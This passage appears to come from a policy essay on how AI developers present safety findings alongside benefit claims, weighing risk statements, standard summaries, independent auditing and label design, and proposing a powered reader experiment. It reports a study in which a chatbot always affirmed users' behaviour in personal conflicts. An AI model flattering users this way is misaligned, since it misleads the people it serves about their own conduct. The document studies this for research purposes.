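Chakravorti proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" on how Anthropic's products could harm people who are not its shareholders. Anthropic would have to report what has worked to prevent overreliance on AI, including who checks the output and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. These disclosures are more useful than a general warning because an outsider could check them. Chakravorti argues that investors need them too, since AI's productivity gains look larger when nobody counts the cost of checking its work.

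The proposal needs a rule for attributing harms to companies. Chakravorti's examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who had to label toxic content. Neither harm came from Anthropic's products. A voluntary statement would also lack the threat of investor lawsuits, which encourages companies to be thorough in a prospectus.

Nobody has tested how people would respond to a Public Risk Statement. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that investors bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares in November despite the warnings. That sale is little help in predicting the public's response, because the investors may have read the risks and thought the price fair. Most people have no similar purchase to refuse, so the statement would matter mainly if regulators, journalists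 or courts used it.

### Safety findings first

Putting safety findings first takes almost no work, because the company only has to reorder its text. Readers could then form a view of the safeguards before they read about the benefits. The search-page experiment on food and water gives this layout some support, since a summary of harms affected attitudes more when it appeared at the top of the page.

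A company could also follow the rule without informing readers, by opening with its most flattering safety result or with a small admission that makes them trust everything after it. A better rule would require the most serious finding first, although someone would have to decide which finding that is. In a launch post, where customers mainly want to know what the product does, a company might respond by cutting the safety section to one line and leaving the rest to the system card.

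### A fixed summary of serious findings

If every company had to answer the same questions in the same order on a page or two, readers could compare developers and would notice any question left blank. Including only serious findings would limit argument dilution, and the drug facts box shows how much a standard table can improve understanding.

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, tested a short card that lists an AI system's benefits, its risks and the measures against those risks. Their 235 American participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Each person used the card for one of two invented supermarket systems and a full report for the other. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park. Participants then wrote an email supporting or opposing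 the system, and two of the researchers marked the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document each writer had used.

| Participants | Average mark with the report | Average mark with the card |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 |

The compliance experts also finished about two and a half minutes sooner with the card. They resemble the specialists who read system cards more than most participants in other experiments do, and writing a recommendation is more like an aide's work than rating one's trust is.

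Writers earned high marks for a clear recommendation with specific and varied arguments, so they could earn a 5 and still be wrong about the system. Bogucka and colleagues did not give participants strong and weak versions of the safeguards, so the results can't show whether the card helped participants tell the two apart. Nor can the results show what would happen without the benefits, because both the card and the report included them.

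Some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions. Showing the same records at different levels of detail could address this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that displays test results in one mode for researchers and another for policy readers. A fixed format also needs an open question, such as "What is the worst problem not covered above?", because a new danger may not fit any of the standard questions.

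### One standard of proof for both kinds of claim

Companies could also support their benefit claims and safety claims with equal care. For safety claims, they could follow the example of McCaslin and colleagues, who drew on advice from 23 experts to write a checklist and a three-page template for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. A developer should state which version of the model it tested, how many questions the test had, how uncertain the results are and how people performed on a comparable test. It should also state which results would show that the model has a dangerous ability or lacks it.

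The same questions apply to benefits. The table shows some of them for an invented safety claim and for Anthropic's example of an Ebola report that used to take up to a day.

| Question | "Our filters stop requests for help with weapons" | "Staff now produce the report in under an hour" |
|---|---|---|
| How many cases? | Number of requests that testers tried | Number of reports that staff timed |
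| Compared with what? | The previous model's filters | The same staff without AI |
| What would count against it? | More than a set share of requests getting through | More errors, or hours spent correcting them |
| Who checked? | The company or an outside tester | The company or the health office |

The best evidence for this option comes from the fund advertisements, where participants discounted high returns once they knew how many funds the company ran. Nobody has tested whether such figures also protect readers' judgment of safeguards.

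Companies still report too little about how they test their models. Reuel and colleagues analysed about 102,000 published test results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Where they could pair a developer's report with an outsider's, the developers had provided none of these details and the outsiders had provided 16.6% of them.

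Better reporting takes time, and developers have little of it before a launch. Some details could also help people misuse a model. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving such details to an independent body and publishing that body's statement instead. Their standard covers how well a developer reports a test, so a company could meet it by fully describing a poor test. With benefits, companies might also drop modest examples they can't fully document and keep slogans too vague to check.

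### Outside checking

No layout helps if the findings in it are wrong. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that transparency alone can't justify trust in leading AI companies, because many important details are confidential and take an expert to interpret. They want independent auditors to verify companies' safety and security claims using non-public information.

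Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, from the lower levels, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where auditors could rule out significant deception. They regard the lowest level as the best of current practice and recommend the next one as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two are not yet feasible.

A two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows why auditors' incentives matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers changed the arrangements to reward accuracy.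 Their auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The evidence for this option is stronger than for the others, because the reform changed companies' behavior as well as people's opinions of them. It also shows that an outside check can be worthless when the company controls the checker. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since inspectors can measure emissions against a legal limit, while experts still disagree about how to measure a model's safeguards.

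Auditing is also the most expensive option. Companies have to share secrets, and there are too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for rules to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, and for research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They add that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change often.

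Outsiders would probably disagree with developers fairly often. In Reuel and colleagues' data, only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-test pairs. But where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half of the groups. Some of these differences may come from running the test in different ways, which readers should also know.

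An auditor's approval could also create a halo effect. A reader who sees "independently audited" may credit the company with more than the auditor examined, so the summary should state what the audit covered and how much the auditor accepted without checking.

### Disclosure as a design problem

All five options assume that people will use the information they receive. Prajod (2026) argues in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* that disclosure is a design problem that professionals too often treat as a matter of compliance. Prajod draws on an experiment in which 34 people read news with different labels about the use of AI in writing it. Those who saw a detailed label, covering matters such as human oversight and how to report errors, trusted the news less than those who saw a one-line label.

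Participants still wanted the information, and several suggested a small button that would open the details, so readers could choose when to look. Prajod also warns that people may scroll past a long disclosure and assume the publisher is being open because the disclosure is there.

The sample was very small, and lower trust is not always a failure, since someone who learns that AI drafted an article may have good reason to trust it less. The FDA's finding that few people open a link to more information is another reason to doubt the button. AI companies could sensibly compromise by printing the serious findings where everyone will see them and putting only the supporting detail behind a button.

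A more serious difficulty is that a disclosure may change what people think of a source without changing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, June 2026) tested this with 2,610 people, who discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always treated their behaviour as reasonable. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner throughout the conversation. The mildest banner stated only that the chatbot was AI, and had no detectable effect. A stronger one warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

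The table gives the effects of the two stronger labels in standard deviations, compared with no label.

| Outcome | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one had been in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
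| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

People who saw the stronger labels thought less of the chatbot, but its flattery apparently influenced them about as much as before. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such labels may give a false sense of protection.

The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The strongest label reduced the chatbot's apparent objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they had been right by nearly as much, 0.09. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on that belief runs from a reduction of 0.20 to an increase of 0.02, so it includes reductions larger than 0.15, the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The interval for the same label's effect on people's intention to repair the conflict does exclude an improvement of that size.

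Even with that caution, the experiment shows why stated opinions are a weak measure of whether a layout works. Readers might report less trust in a company after a warning but still judge its safeguards too generously. A benefit narrative might raise their reported trust without making them judge the safeguards any less strictly. Researchers therefore have to ask people to judge safeguards whose quality is already known.

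### A test with four groups

Researchers could write a realistic report for an invented developer in two versions. In the strong version, outsiders tested the safeguards and the developer fixed the failures before release. In the weak version, the developer ran a few tests itself and released the model without fixing the failures. Independent experts should first confirm that the strong version describes better safeguards.

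Half of the readers of each version would also read a benefit passage, perhaps about a new medicine, with no information about safeguards or the company's general competence. The other half would read an equally long passage on a dull subject, such as the company's offices, so that length or distraction would not explain any difference. Everyone would then rate the safeguards from 0 to 10.

These invented ratings show two possible results:

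| | Strong safeguards | Weak safeguards | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the benefit passage | 7 | 4 | 3 | 5.5 |
| With it, if readers only become more lenient | 8 | 5 | 3 | 6.5 |
| With it, if readers discriminate less well | 7 | 6 | 1 | 6.5 |

The average rises by one point in both cases, so reporting only the average would hide the difference. If a regulator passed any developer rated above 5.5, the weak developer would still fail on the lenient readers' ratings but would pass on the ratings of readers who discriminate less well. Leniency is also easier to correct, because raising the pass mark by one point would restore the original verdicts.

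Real effects will probably be much smaller, so the experiment needs many readers. Let δ be the smallest change in the gap worth detecting, measured in standard deviations of the ratings. The number of readers in each group is then:

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% two-sided significance threshold, and the 0.84 from setting an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists (80% power). The formula multiplies by 4 because the change in the gap combines four averages, each with its own random error. For a change of 0.2 standard deviations, n is 4 × 7.84 / 0.04, or about 784 readers per group and 3,136 in all. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the experiment could detect a fall in the gap from 3 points to 2.6.

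The same readers would be enough to detect a smaller change in leniency, about 0.1 standard deviations, because that comparison has half of the sample on each side. But detecting a change of that size in the gap would take four times as many people, or 12,544.

An experiment with 3,136 readers is feasible. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 2,800 people online and paid them $12 an hour. At that rate, paying 3,136 readers for 15 minutes each would cost about $9,400, before the recruitment platform's fees.

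Each additional layout, such as one that puts safety findings first or uses a fixed summary, would require another 1,568 readers in two groups, one reading about strong safeguards and the other about weak ones. Researchers could also test the investors' remedy by asking some readers to assess the benefits explicitly before they rate the safeguards.

Readers should also decide whether the release is acceptable, after some read about a large benefit and others about a small one. A layout succeeds if the size of the benefit affects that decision but not their rating of the safeguards. If the size affects neither, the layout has only hidden information that readers needed.

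Ratings are stated opinions, so readers should also do practical tasks. They could divide ten days of inspections between this developer and another, choose three documents to request, or look for a test the developer had failed to run. Using several invented developers would make the result less likely to depend on the wording of one report.

### Officials and journalists

Researchers are unlikely to recruit 3,136 AI regulators. They could instead have each official read four reports about different invented developers, one for each combination of strong or weak safeguards with or without a benefit passage. This allows comparisons between ratings from the same official, so it matters less that some people give higher ratings than others. If one person's ratings of different developers correlate at 0.5, the number needed to detect the same 0.2 change falls to 784 × (1 − 0.5), or about 392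 people in total. It would be somewhat higher if benefit passages affected some officials much more than others.

With only 100 officials, the experiment could reliably detect changes of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so a null result would rule out a large effect but not a small one. Researchers in several countries could detect smaller effects by using the same materials and pooling their results.

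The weakness of this design is that officials may guess its purpose once they have seen reports with and without good news. Researchers could vary the order of the reports, spread them over several weeks among unrelated ones, and check whether each official's first rating fits the pattern of their later ones.

Journalists could write a headline, a short story and three questions for the company, and editors who had not seen the reports' benefit passages could score how closely the questions probed the safeguards. For legislators, a field experiment may work better than a survey. Like Schiff and Schiff, researchers could email legislators' offices, offer each one a version of a briefing on a real developer, and record whether staff asked for the developer's test results. The briefings would have to be accurate, so researchers could vary the benefit passage but not invent weak safeguards. Instead,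 they would need to choose developers whose safeguards independent experts had already ranked.
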